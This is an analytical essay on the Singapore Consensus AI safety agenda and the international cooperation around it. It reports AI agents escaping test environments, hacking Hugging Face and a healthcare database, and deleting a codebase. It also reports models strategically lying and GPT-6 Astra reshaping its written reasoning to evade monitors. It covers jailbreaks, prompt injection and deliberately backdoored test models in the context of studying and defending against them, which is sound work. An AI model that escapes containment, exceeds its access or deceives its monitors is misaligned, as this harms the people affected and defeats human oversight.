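A jailbreak is a request designed to get round a model's safeguards. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that attackers still routinely succeeded. The 2026 edition cites a competition that found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems, but also reports that breaking the safeguards of leading models now takes much more effort. This is reassuring for a retailer, whose typical attacker is a customer trying to get free goods, but less so where the attacker has time and money.

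Prompt injection is a different problem because the customer may be innocent. The chatbot reads invoices, product reviews and web pages, and if somebody has hidden instructions in one of them, it may follow them as though they came from the retailer. The retailer could lose money this way if the chatbot can pay refunds, whereas a chatbot that only talks would just embarrass it.

The development part of the 2025 text does not mention prompt injection. The 2026 edition lists defences against it as a priority for AI agents, but the section it refers officials to covers only attempts to get harmful output from a model. Developers have meanwhile made some progress. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, that the model resists both prompt injection and jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the company's own assessment, and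 even a much better model can fail too often to be trusted with a bank account.

The chatbot can also give false answers when no one is attacking it. Song and colleagues distinguish dishonesty, where a system states something that it internally represents as false, from incompetence, where its internal assessment is wrong. If the chatbot wrongly promises that the warranty covers water damage because it is incompetent, it needs better data or a rule that it must quote the warranty, but if it is dishonest, it may need a different reward. Researchers can sometimes read from a model's internal workings what it treats as true, but when they can't, the distinction has no practical meaning. The 2026 edition reports that hallucinations have become less common in leading models, while researchers have documented cases of strategic dishonesty.

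### Leaving out autonomy, generality or intelligence

Developers can also make a system safer by making it less capable. The Singapore Consensus depicts artificial general intelligence as the overlap of three circles representing autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). Song and colleagues argue that systems with all three are the hardest to align or control, and they give familiar machines as examples of systems that lack at least one.

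| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | High | Low | High |
| Artificial general intelligence | High | High | High |

The car could still kill someone, but the risk of people losing control of it in the wider sense is negligible, because it can only drive. By the same reasoning, the retailer could require staff to approve large refunds, remove the model's knowledge of subjects unrelated to shopping, or use a smaller model, since most customers ask simple questions.

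The 2025 edition listed these as three short research headings, and the 2026 edition covers what works in more detail. It recommends "sandboxing", which restricts what an agent can affect, and cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Unlearning makes models safer but prevents some legitimate uses of the knowledge. The weakness of the whole approach is commercial, because a company that sells an assistant able to do anything will not readily sell a more limited one. The 2026 edition notes that leading systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that the methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always competitive.

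Limits on individual systems can also fail when the systems are used together. Researchers have shown that someone can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so a set of modest systems may help with something that none of them would do alone.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

The most ambitious part of the 2025 agenda on design concerns systems with guarantees. Proving a guarantee takes a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a precise requirement, as Žikelić's work on controllers showed. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also lists a model of the system itself. Ordinary software can meet these conditions. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers checked mathematically against its specification. Programmers know the machine such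 software will run on, but the designer of an AI system knows only part of its surroundings.

The retailer could still put a small program between the chatbot and the payment system to reject any refund above £50 that lacks a staff member's approval. Engineers can prove that this program behaves correctly for every message the chatbot might send. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if a prompt injection has taken over the chatbot.

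*Containment Verification* (2026) applies this idea to the software around an AI agent and describes what the proof leaves out. The proof covers a mathematical description of the software, not the running program, and ignores timing, hardware faults and information that leaks through indirect channels. It can only establish properties of the actions and states that the framework's designers chose to describe. In one experiment, the proof succeeded and every automatic check passed even though nothing was monitoring the agent's safety, because the requirements were true only in an empty sense. Similarly, a program that records no refunds satisfies the rule that every recorded refund above £50 must have an approval.

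Supporters of guaranteed safety want to go well beyond refund limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the main source for this part of the 2025 agenda, proposes combining a safety specification, a "world model" that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that checks the system or its outputs against both. This approach would not depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone could interpret it. Where a full proof isn't achievable, a proven upper limit on the probability of failure would be enough, much as regulators accept for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

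Another proposal is to have an AI system turn what it has learned into ordinary code, and then prove properties of that code. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this works for only part of what a system knows, just as a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does.

Sceptics doubt that any of this will reach the most capable systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several of their arguments. One is that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. Another is that people make mistakes in formal reasoning, so "provable safety" is never completely certain. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that verification has limits that more computing power would not remove, because any sound verification system rests on a limited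 amount of information, and individual cases can contain more information than the system can handle.

The incompleteness argument is a weaker objection to the programme than it seems, because a developer only needs to certify the system it wants to release and can design that system to be certifiable. Unexpected behaviour also matters less if a verified gate limits its effects. The need for a world model is a more serious obstacle, and it also keeps Žikelić's method from extending to chatbots. Verifying a refund requires a model of a ledger, but verifying a conversation with a distressed customer would require a model of a person.

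The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the danger comes through actions that can be listed in advance, such as payments, file deletions and orders for laboratory materials, rather than through persuasion or bad advice. Verified gates on the listed actions could be valuable even around a very capable model. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that current methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems. The 2026 edition repeats this almost word for word, merges the section on guaranteed design into the one on verification, and adds that the methods are not yet common or practical for frontier AI.

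### Testing, looking inside and planting flaws

Most verification is still adversarial testing. Testers may have only a customer's access, or they may be able to retrain the model through the developer's interface or alter its parameters directly. Testers with more access usually find more faults. The 2026 edition notes that human experts and automated attacks consistently get leading systems to behave harmfully.

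A chatbot that behaves well with people may fail when it deals with other AI systems. Song and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but not among other self-driving cars. By 2026 this had become a practical problem, since a customer might send a shopping agent to argue for a refund. The second edition adds a section on interactions between AI systems and says that developers don't currently train agents based on language models for them.

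Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. Its mechanistic branch studies the computation inside the model. In the retailer's case, an engineer might find the internal pattern that marks a statement as false and check whether it is active when the chatbot promises a refund. In 2025, Song and colleagues hoped such tools could expose deception and confirm that unlearning had worked, but said the tools still had to beat simpler methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Some developers now use them in their safety evaluations and to monitor running systems, but the 2026 edition says it is still unclear whether they offer a practical advantage. The new edition adds an approach borrowed from psychology, which studies how consistently a model maintains a particular character, but considers this unlikely to be enough for very strong assurances.

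Deliberately flawed test models, or model organisms, help to show whether these methods can be trusted. The retailer could give its auditors a chatbot that makes false promises only when a customer mentions a certain brand, and see whether they notice. Song and colleagues compare this to testing treatments on mice with an induced disease. The retailer learns something important if the auditors miss the planted flaw, but less if they find it, because a flaw that arises by itself during training may look quite different. The 2026 edition has no section on this supposedly neglected area, although researchers continue to build such models.

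### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. If the retailer's chatbot writes that the customer is angry and that promising a refund will calm him down, an overseer can catch the false promise before it goes out. The 2025 agenda treated such text mainly as unreliable evidence, because models sometimes give a logical argument for an answer they took from a hint.

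In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, researchers slipped hints into test questions and checked how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures may exaggerate how unreliable the models' written reasoning is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

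Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, made a more hopeful case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, can do only a fixed amount of step-by-step processing before it produces each token, so to reason for longer it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. It needs to write out its reasoning for hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones too. A model planning something complicated and harmful would probably have to leave a readable trace.

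They called this opportunity fragile. More training that rewards only final answers could make the written reasoning drift away from readable English, training on that reasoning could teach models to hide things, and new architectures might reason without words. They also warned that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety, since a model may do the harmful part of its thinking internally. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) turned these concerns into two conditions for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. The reasoning must stay readable, and the developer must show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning.

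Events in 2026 weakened the first condition. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning looked like, and presented this as reassuring. By September this no longer held for the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested whether models could change their written reasoning on request, using more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all. Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper on how fragile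 the monitoring of written reasoning was.

These results don't show that Astra hides misconduct in ordinary use, because OpenAI obtained them largely by instructing the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. So Astra seems to behave better, but it also gives its overseers less information, which makes the improvement harder to confirm.

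Later research suggests that Astra is part of a trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as their pretraining improves. It also found that reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, can increase their control over what they write. Each finding is relevant to one of the roadmap's conditions. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reached a similar conclusion from the UK institute's own tests of unreleased models.

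Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulated security test by the same institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reported that the monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when given only the actions, and 51 per cent when also given the full reasoning. Perhaps the written justifications persuaded it. Models from the same family may also overlook the same problems, and OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result. Other researchers have found cases in which reading the reasoning helped.

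The 2026 edition, finished before Astra's release, moves its discussion of models' written reasoning from verification to control and asks researchers to keep that reasoning honest and readable. OpenAI still wants to preserve written reasoning, but it now also stresses the need to audit models in ways that don't depend on it, and is looking into monitoring their internal activity. That would mean relying more on interpretability, though in July the Singapore Consensus still described its practical advantage as unproven.

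## Research that rivals have reason to share

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote the 2025 warning about models' written reasoning together, although their employers compete for the same customers. Song and colleagues hoped for more work of this kind. They use the term "area of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would gain by sharing widely, even with competitors, and they name five examples. Their argument runs as follows:

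1. Some safety knowledge gives its owner little competitive edge, so sharing it costs little.
2. When an AI system causes an accident or helps a criminal, the harm damages every company and country.
3. Rivals therefore gain by sharing such knowledge, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety information and standards.

This suited Singapore, which was hosting American and Chinese guests, because companies and states could take part out of self-interest without having to trust each other's good intentions.

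But a company that benefits from its rivals' reports may not benefit from making its own. Suppose two laboratories could each tell the other how an agent escaped its test environment. The teller loses *c* through embarrassment and lost advantage, and the listener gains *b* from the lesson. The teller also gains *a*, since a safer rival causes fewer of the accidents that hurt them both. If *a* is greater than *c*, each laboratory does best by telling, whatever the other does. If *a* is less than *c* but *a* + *b* is greater than *c*, both do better when both tell than when neither does, yet each does best by listening and staying silent. For example, if *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, each laboratory gains 2 when both tell and nothing when neither does. If only one tells, it loses 1 and the other gains 3.

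Song and colleagues' definition fits information that companies would share without any agreement. Much safety information probably isn't like that, and rivals will share it only if they have some assurance that the others will too.

### Where cooperation carries the least risk

The idea comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, published the same month as the Singapore meeting. Five of its 22 authors, including Bengio and Mindermann, contributed to the 2025 Consensus, and Bucknall joined them for the 2026 edition. None of the 22 listed a Chinese institution, so the paper mostly shows what one side thinks it could safely share.

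Rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. A safer Soviet arsenal benefited the Americans even if they got nothing in return, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues add other motives, such as making a rival more predictable or sharing costs that no country wants to pay alone, as with the International Space Station. Academics need less persuading to cooperate, and in 2017 China overtook the UK as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

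Bucknall and colleagues rated four fields of technical work in which cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters against four risks. Cooperation might speed up AI progress everywhere, including in dangerous abilities. It might help the rival more than its partner. It might expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. It might also let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The ratings are reasoned judgements, not the results of an experiment or a survey.

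| Field | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as agreed safety frameworks | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems and hardware | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of what systems can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
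| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that protocols and verification are the easier fields for rivals, without advising against cooperation on evaluations and infrastructure.

The ranking covers only risk, since Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits to later work. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, so rivals can discuss them safely but learn little from doing so. The benefit comes from everyone following the same procedure. No field scores worse than "moderate", partly because the list includes only fields already proposed for cooperation, and partly because several ratings assume that the partners will avoid sensitive topics.

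Even protocols can be misused. World Trade Organisation rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have pushed standards through an international body and then used these rules as cover to impose those standards on foreign companies in China. They consider such misuse the exception.

### The five examples

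Risk thresholds are the easiest for rivals to share. A developer that publishes the level of danger at which it would hold back a model tells competitors almost nothing about how to build one. It gains if they adopt a similar limit, because it would lose customers if it stopped alone. Companies were already moving in this direction before the meeting. Bucknall and colleagues count 13 further developers that agreed to publish safety frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, and 17 companies signed voluntary commitments issued by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Bengio and colleagues list two people from that academy among the contributors for 2026.

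The second example is a warning that a new system could help criminals around the world, which a company or country may want to share so that others can prepare. Song and colleagues make one exception, for methods of drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system, which could be sensitive to share. Bucknall and colleagues show why with the instruction "think step by step", which made language models much better at many tasks. Testers use it to find a model's limits, and some developers now build it into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to create that ability measure their progress.

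The exception is awkward because Song and colleagues list better ways of eliciting harmful capabilities among their research goals in the same passage. One system, for example, explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code. A warning that left out the Morse code would not help other developers much, but including it would also help criminals. Double-blind testing is a partial solution, since it lets a tester use a secret method on a rival's model without revealing the method. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that a secure environment can keep test data private.

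Verification mechanisms would let rivals check whether the others keep their promises. Song and colleagues describe tools built into AI chips that show who is running what, and how much of it, and that could help check compliance with an international agreement. Such checks can reveal little else if the parties agree beforehand on what to inspect. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, states flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how it is secured, and a partner might plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools openly and paying people to find such flaws. The engineering is still at an early stage, so no finished tool is available to share.

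The other two examples deal with failures. Song and colleagues want companies to log what their agents do and pool reports of serious incidents. They also want researchers to compare how well companies' risk-management frameworks work, but acknowledge that companies disclose too little for anyone to do this properly. This is evidence against the simple form of the argument, because if openness benefited each company individually, companies should already be sharing more. They seem to prefer learning from others without disclosing their own information.

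### Safety research that sells

The first premise, that safety knowledge gives little competitive edge, fails for reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the field's best-known results. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it turned out to make models more useful as well as better behaved. Its inventors published it, and developers now widely use it to make commercial products.

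Bucknall and colleagues give this method as an example of the problem and propose choosing topics carefully. For example, a way of proving how much computing power went into a training run will probably not make the resulting model better. The 2025 agenda was similarly cautious and referred to "certain safety advances". Bengio and colleagues go further in the 2026 edition. They write that research on managing AI's risks is "often" an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and that sharing the findings has "little to no competitive cost". They cite Bucknall and colleagues for this, but that paper covers only four fields and leaves out research on making models more truthful or harder to attack, where a safer model is also a better product.

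Tests pose a different problem, since a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training for a high score does some good if the test measures safety. But a developer that trains on the questions themselves may improve little except the score. Rivals can avoid most of this problem by sharing the software that runs tests and keeping their questions private. The international network of AI safety institutes did something like this in a 2024 pilot, using the UK institute's Inspect and Project Moonshot, a tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

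### Whom an incident hurts

Events in 2026 supported the second premise, that incidents harm everyone. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon said that their own systems had hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Governments responded in September with a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It refers to capable AI systems getting round testing safeguards. Its demands apply to developers in general, not only OpenAI, so OpenAI's accident increased the pressure on all its competitors.

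But the harm was uneven. The immediate victims included Hugging Face and an Australian national healthcare database, which an OpenAI agent breached in September. Australian leaders then said they were considering legal action and new laws. The company with the most useful information about an incident therefore has the most to fear from publishing it, and a competitor may win over its customers in the meantime.

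States also have conflicting interests. An engineered pandemic could spread across borders, so no government has much reason to hide a warning about one. But a government that spies on a rival's networks may not want their security flaws fixed. The case for sharing is therefore weaker for cyber incidents than for biological ones, although Bengio and colleagues include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among their priorities for officials.

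### Aviation's regulators and treaties

Song and colleagues write that competing aircraft manufacturers "voluntarily share data about aircraft accidents", but much of this sharing is compulsory. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its later standards, the country where an airliner on an international flight crashes must open an investigation, and the manufacturer's country may take part. National regulators also require aircraft to be certified before they fly. Boeing and Airbus compete under these rules, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what they would share if nobody could make them. A crash is also hard to hide, whereas an AI company may be the only one to know that its agent briefly got out of a test environment.

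Aviation does have voluntary reporting, mainly for near misses. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report an unintentional one. This is a better model for AI than the one Song and colleagues chose, but people keep reporting partly because a regulator that could punish them agrees not to. In most countries, AI developers have no such regulator.

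Rivals sometimes cooperate without any authority above them, as the Americans and Soviets did, but such arrangements depend on both sides continuing to want them. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. A better defence of the aviation analogy is that aviation's system took decades to build and AI could start with a small part of it.

### The October 2026 proposal

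In September 2026, Teo compared AI with aviation, according to CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026). The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that a declaration that month called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, which Norway and Finland hosted to follow up the declaration, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents.

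CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* describes a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and consider a wider framework only once they knew what worked. Wong named the Singapore Consensus among the existing efforts to build on.

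He also wanted to hear from AI users. Most of what the public knows about how safe leading models are comes from their developers, he said, but governments and businesses run into serious failures and near misses that may not trigger any reporting requirement. This is the most promising part of the proposal, because users have less reason than developers to keep quiet. A hospital that reports that its AI agent tried to open the wrong patients' records gives no competitor an advantage. But the hospital usually sees only what the agent did, and the developer would have to explain why.

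Bucknall and colleagues class agreement on categories as a protocol, the area they consider safest. They had suggested a common definition of an AI incident because the existing public databases rely on news articles and miss incidents that never reach the press. Their low risk rating applies to the reporting form, not to what people write on it. A useful report on how an agent escaped describes a security flaw that an attacker could try to exploit in other companies' systems. Members of the pilot would have to decide who may read such a report before the developers have fixed the flaw.

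Another weakness is that a pilot among the declaration's supporters would lack the United States and China, whose governments have the most power over the leading developers. User reports would partly make up for this, since people in Singapore and Norway use American and Chinese models. A small group would also give each member fewer reports in return for its own. Wong argues for starting small because it builds confidence, which matters if the main obstacle is the fear that others will receive reports without sharing their own.

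Developers have begun to disclose some incidents themselves. In mid-September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and publishing cases of misaligned behaviour and reported six of them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The company evidently thought this was worth doing without waiting for its rivals, though silence after the summer's headlines would also have hurt it.

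Progress since the meeting has been slow. Finland and Norway promised expert-level talks without setting a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that the experts will discuss possible international mechanisms.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the broader idea at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. He asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted common terminology (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026), which is close to Wong's first step. Under the framework,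 countries would report serious incidents across borders, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, which found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. But a company that expects to pay damages has a strong reason not to report such incidents. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from blame. Wong spoke of respecting security and commercial sensitivities, and to work, a pilot scheme would probably also need legal protection for those who report.

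Many countries would also struggle to take part. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites UN figures of about 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A government without such a team can hardly act on others' warnings or investigate an incident well enough to report it.

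## How the agenda was received and used

Many people have praised the Singapore Consensus, but few have visibly acted on it. Evidence of its influence comes in four grades. A mention shows that somebody knew of the text. An endorsement also shows that they judged it right or useful, and counts for more from someone who did not help write it. Use in a decision means that a funder, company or government cited the text as a reason for a choice. A measurable change would be more research or money on a topic than there would have been without the Consensus.

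### Press coverage and other mentions

Davies's Euronews article on the release presented the findings as showing how AI can be made safer, although the agenda mostly lists unsolved problems. She wrote that "leaders from 11 countries" had attended, including the US, China and the EU. The contributors included no US federal official and nobody from a Chinese ministry, so her readers probably thought the meeting carried more political weight than it did.

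Both people she quoted, Max Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, sat on the committee that had drafted the agenda. Xue called it a "promising sign" that the global community was coming together. Euronews also ran a pull quote under Xue's name saying that rival governments don't want nuclear accidents in each other's countries, but in the body of the article, the remark is Tegmark's. The error makes an American campaigner's view look like a Chinese scholar's account of how governments think.

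Will Knight wrote about the text for Wired, and the regulatory news service MLex described it as a roadmap in *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus*. Coverage of the second edition was also favourable. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* (2026) credits it with having "established global priorities", though its contributors did not all agree on how to order them.

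*Strengthening global AI Safety*, by IMDA officials, was published by the OECD with a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own, so it is not an OECD endorsement. The officials hoped that governments would use the Consensus as a research roadmap, that the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would use it as a common language for coordinating research and regulation, and that it would draw more universities into safety research. They gave no example of anyone doing these things, which is unsurprising so soon after the release.

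There is little evidence that researchers have used the text. One arXiv search for papers citing the 2025 edition returned only the 2026 edition, but such a search can miss papers that name the Consensus only in their reference lists, so the true number of citations is probably higher. FAR.AI lists the 2025 text among its own research, but FAR.AI's co-founder contributed to the text. Singapore's AI Safety Institute lists Bengio and colleagues' revised edition on its resources page, near its joint test of AI agents with South Korea's institute. The test fits the agenda well, but their presence on the same page does not show that one led to the other.

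### Endorsements from outside

The clearest outside endorsements came at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Lee Tiedrich, moderating a panel that included Minister Josephine Teo, cited the Consensus as evidence that Singapore was "at the forefront of AI governance" (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). Tiedrich was not a complete outsider, since she was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

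Later that day Eileen Donahoe, a former US special envoy for digital freedom, moderated another panel. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she named the Consensus and the International AI Safety Report among the frameworks that policymakers could now draw on. This is probably the best endorsement on record, since she contributed to neither edition of the Consensus. But AI Safety Connect, which organised the panel, has links to the Consensus through Cyrus Hodes, who contributed to both editions.

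Donahoe then asked Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, what he had learned from building and implementing such frameworks. Cormann talked about the OECD's work and did not mention the Consensus. He said 50 countries now adhere to the OECD's AI principles, and 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on how they manage AI risks under the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process.

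Governments can adhere to the OECD principles, and companies can file reports under the Hiroshima code. Both are stronger kinds of uptake than the Consensus has had, but its organisers gave governments and companies nothing to sign or file, so the lack of formal endorsements partly reflects its design.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta again had people among the contributors in 2026, as did the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, which suggests that they saw some value in the first edition. But none of the five companies sent anyone it had sent in 2025, so the agenda does not seem to have gained a regular advocate inside any of them.

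In September 2026 Teo called it "encouraging" that an OpenAI article on safety standards had highlighted Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. OpenAI's endorsement of the institute is little evidence of what it thinks of the Consensus research agenda.

### Singapore's use of its own text

Singapore's government has cited the Consensus more visibly than anyone else. According to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Singapore brought two projects to the summit. One was a network of institutions that use AI in scientific research, which Singapore had prepared with India and Canada. The summit endorsed it. The other was the second International Scientific Exchange. The ministry presented the Consensus as the achievement of the first exchange and the reason to hold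 another.

In New Delhi, Teo used aviation to explain Singapore's interest in safety research. Singapore does not own the technology in the aircraft that use its airport, she said, but it has to care about how companies build and maintain them and how controllers direct them. On Donahoe's panel she gave the example of the Airbus A380, which disturbs the air so much that the next aircraft has to wait longer before take-off. A transport minister cannot set the distance between aircraft arbitrarily. Officials need research, then tests and simulations in different weather, and finally a standard that other countries share, because an airline would struggle if every airport had its own.

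On this account, the Consensus is the start of a long process. It helps identify what scientists need to find out, and other people then have to turn the findings into tests and standards. Donahoe's final question was about priorities for the next 12 months, and Digital Watch reports that Teo chose updating the Consensus and improving testing tools.

She was more cautious about Southeast Asia. She said ASEAN cooperation should start with "near and present dangers", because her fellow ministers might lose interest if the conversation felt too theoretical. Her examples were cyberattacks and AI-generated abusive images, and the images upset almost every policymaker she met. The 2025 edition devoted much of its space to problems that few of those ministers face yet, which fits poorly with the hope that the Consensus would become ASEAN's common language. The 2026 edition is closer to what she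 described, with separate entries for officials on cyber misuse and image-based abuse. The rise in such incidents is enough to explain the change, though neighbouring countries' concerns may have contributed.

When Teo opened the second meeting in May 2026, she said she hoped the research projects chosen through the Consensus would "move us from dialogue to action", which suggests that she still regarded the first year's work as dialogue. She also said she had told Tegmark that morning that the work had proved unexpectedly timely.

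The text also serves the Singapore government's goal of strengthening the country's position as "a trusted hub for open exchange", which is included in the *NAIS update* (2026), a revision of the national AI strategy. Ministers can cite the two meetings and two published editions as evidence of that position.

In September Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on Singapore's ties with China that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and communication. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports his reason for seeking such agreement, "so that competition does not become recklessness". His argument closely resembles the Singapore Consensus's argument about areas of mutual interest, but by then it was common enough that he could have taken it from many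 places.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave the Consensus its most prominent mention in his October 2026 speech to 22 countries and the European Commission, in which he proposed the incident-reporting pilot. He argued against an "elaborate new international architecture" and wanted small groups of interested countries to develop practical tools. According to CNA, he said these groups could draw on the Consensus and the work of the UN's Independent Scientific Panel on AI.

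The pilot matches one of the 2026 edition's priorities, but it probably has other origins. In February Cormann had described a common framework for reporting AI incidents under the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that Singapore co-chairs with South Korea. He thought it could grow into an international response centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories without penalising companies that report in good faith. Wong's own model was aviation. His mention of the Consensus in his speech is therefore not evidence that the text led to the pilot.

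### Decisions and measurable changes

The offers of funding that Teo mentioned in May 2026 come closest to showing that the agenda was used in a decision, but without a named funder or a sum, outsiders cannot check whether any money followed. Singapore's own grant calls on related subjects seem to have other origins. Teo wanted to bring the 2025 results to the digital ministers at ATxSummit, but that does not show that the ministers used them.

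It is unclear whether officials in Washington, Beijing or Brussels have drawn on the Singapore Consensus in their own documents, or whether private funders have used it without citing it.

It would be difficult to prove that the agenda changed which research gets funded, even if it had. The agenda draws mostly on existing ones. If a foundation starts paying for research on models with deliberately planted flaws, it may have got the idea from the Singapore Consensus, from an earlier agenda, or from the researcher who applied. The simplest way to find out would be for funders to ask applicants which agendas influenced their proposals. Without such records, a rise in spending on the listed topics would show only that other people also found them promising.

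The wider trend is discouraging, judging by the two editions. In 2025 Song and colleagues called for faster investment in safety research because the science did not "fully cover all risks". In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the science did not "adequately cover some severe risks", and that investment in AI's capabilities continued to outpace safety efforts. They put revenue growth from the leading models at over 400 per cent in a year. The organisers wanted the agenda to speed up investment in safety but have not yet published figures showing that it did, though it would be unfair to expect a research agenda to redirect such a large industry in 15 months.

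### An agenda that binds nobody

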